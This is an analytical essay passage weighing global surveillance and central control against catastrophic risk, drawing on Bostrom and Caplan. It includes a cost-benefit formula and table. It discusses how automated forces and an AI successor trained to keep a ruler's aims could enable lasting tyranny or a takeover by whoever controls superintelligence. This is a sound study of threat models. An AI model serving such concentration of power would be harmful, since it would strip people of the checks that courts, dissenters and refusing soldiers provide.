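Tyrants have always needed the cooperation of many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about one full-time employee for every 180 residents, not counting informers. At that ratio, watching the whole world would take about 45 million employees. The earlier estimate for the High-tech Panopticon, in which AI examines all the recordings first, was 170,000 officers on duty to review alarms, or one for every 48,000 people. A government looking for dissent would get more alarms than one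 looking only for doomsday weapons, but it would still need far fewer staff per resident than the Stasi did.

Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because an elite security unit would not storm the Russian parliament. A ruler with automated forces would have fewer people to persuade. Suppose, for illustration, that a coup needs 20 commanders, who decide independently and each have a 90 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is only 12 per cent. If armed machines reduced the number of commanders to three, the chance that all of them obey would rise to 73 per cent.

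AI might solve Caplan's problem of succession. A founder could leave the government to an AI system trained to share his aims, which would not age or change its aims after contact with other countries. This would work only if developers could make the system keep to those aims reliably, which nobody can yet guarantee. Progress in making AI pursue its owner's goals would therefore make this kind of tyranny easier.

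*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists dictatorships strengthened by AI and a takeover by the people who control superintelligence among the main dangers of rapid technological progress. It warns that such a concentration of power could be extreme and hard to reverse. As safeguards, it proposes spreading data centres and the chip industry across several democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties within and between countries.

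These safeguards conflict with some of the measures that would reduce the danger from individuals. Giving many people access to the most capable AI prevents any ruler from monopolizing it, but also gives access to more potential attackers. Letting anyone download the models would be the best protection against a monopoly, but it would do the least to stop a lone attacker. Letting many companies and governments run powerful models and monitor their customers would reduce the conflict.

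AI could also produce a lasting tyranny without anyone founding a world government, if one country gained a large enough lead to dominate the rest. Keeping many independent states therefore does not eliminate the risk of tyranny, so the danger of central control should be judged by how much it would add to that risk.

Bostrom notes in a footnote that rulers with an AI police force would not need to kill much of their own population to keep power, because the force could suppress any resistance. He adds that automation would create enough wealth to support everyone cheaply. But if Caplan is right that totalitarian governments killed mainly to change people, making rulers secure would not remove their main motive for killing.

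### When central control would be worth it

Let *d* be the reduction in the chance of devastation that central control achieves, and *t* the amount it adds to the chance of lasting tyranny. Let *D* and *T* be how bad devastation and tyranny would be, and *C* the everyday costs, such as lost privacy and innocent people arrested after false alarms. Central control is better only if

dD > tT + C

If centralized control cuts the chance of devastation from 10 to 2 per cent, *d* is 8 percentage points. If devastation and tyranny are equally bad and the everyday drawbacks of control are negligible, control is worth having only if it adds less than 8 points to the chance of tyranny. The table shows how this limit changes under other assumptions.

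| Chance of devastation | Tyranny compared with devastation | Everyday costs, as a share of the loss from devastation | Most that control may add to the chance of tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 10% to 2% | Equally bad | None | 8 points |
| Falls from 10% to 2% | Equally bad | 1% | 7 points |
| Falls from 10% to 2% | Half as bad | None | 16 points |
| Falls from 10% to 2% | Ten times as bad | None | 0.8 points |
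| Falls from 1% to 0.2% | Equally bad | None | 0.8 points |
| Falls from 1% to 0.2% | Equally bad | 1% | Control is never worth it |

By Caplan's guesses, moving from many countries to one would add about 25 percentage points to the chance of tyranny, well above most of these limits. But his guesses cover a thousand years, and the danger from new weapons could also be much greater over that period. Suppose that central control would cut the chance of devastation over the thousand years from 95 to 20 per cent if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and would make no difference if it is false. Someone who accepted Caplan's figures and considered the two disasters equally bad should favour central control only if they thought the hypothesis at least 33 per cent likely. If central control added 12.5 points to the chance of tyranny instead of 25, that threshold would fall to about 17 per cent.

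Nobody can measure these quantities. There has never been a world government, so we have no record of how often one turns tyrannical, and the weapons that would make control necessary do not exist yet. If Ćirković is right that tyranny creates more people who want to destroy the world, control would also reduce the chance of devastation by less than its supporters expect. Even *C*, the everyday harm from control, could be positive or negative. Bostrom points out that a world government might reduce military spending, and that countries have spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons. If such savings outweighed the lost privacy, *C* would be negative.

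How to compare *D* with *T* is partly a moral question, so people who agree on every probability may still disagree about central control. An event that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave most people alive to rebuild, while a tyranny that lasted a thousand years would harm some 40 generations. Someone who cares most about the distant future may therefore consider tyranny much worse, while someone who cares most about people alive today may prefer oppression to a one in seven chance of death.

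### Replies from defenders

Defenders of central control can answer that a world authority doesn't need unlimited power. Under Bostrom's argument, it only has to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and settle disputes that could devastate civilization. But keeping it to those tasks would be hard. In 2008, the council in the English town of Poole used powers from a law on investigating crime to follow a family for about three weeks, because it suspected them of lying about their address to get a child into a popular school. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that this was unlawful. The case shows that officials can use their powers far beyond the intended purpose, though an independent court can check them.

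Courts and other overseers would therefore matter even more under a world government, and they would have less outside help. When Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's telephone records programme, he met journalists in Hong Kong and then took refuge in Russia. British officials pressed the Guardian to destroy its copies of his documents in London, but it continued reporting from New York. The disclosures led to the reviews that found the programme had achieved little, and Congress then replaced it. Under a single government, a person in Snowden's position would have no foreign country to flee to. Dividing control of the system among several independent parties, as Bostrom proposes, could provide some of the same protection, as long as the government could not appoint or dismiss them all.

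The defenders' best reply is that refusing to build a careful system may lead to a worse one. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded American surveillance powers, within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and only one senator voted against it. An attack that killed millions would create much stronger pressure for such powers. If lasting tyranny followed devastation 30 per cent of the time, cutting the chance of devastation from 10 to 2 per cent would also cut the chance of tyranny by 2.4 percentage points. The system could then create up to 10.4 points of new risk, instead of 8, before it did more harm than good.

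This reply is a clearer argument for preparing limited emergency powers in advance, with court oversight and expiry dates, than for creating a world government. In a panic, each country would probably build its own system, and people in the harshest countries might still be able to leave. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that a surveillance system used scrupulously for years would be hard to dismantle, and dangerous if the wrong people gained control of it.

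People may end up under close surveillance even if no government sets out to build such a system. Bostrom describes how they might accept it gradually, through convenient devices, targeted advertising and measures against crimes such as child abuse, until the Panopticon was only a small further step away. If technology is heading there anyway, countries that reject central control will still need strong courts and limits on what officials may do with the recordings.
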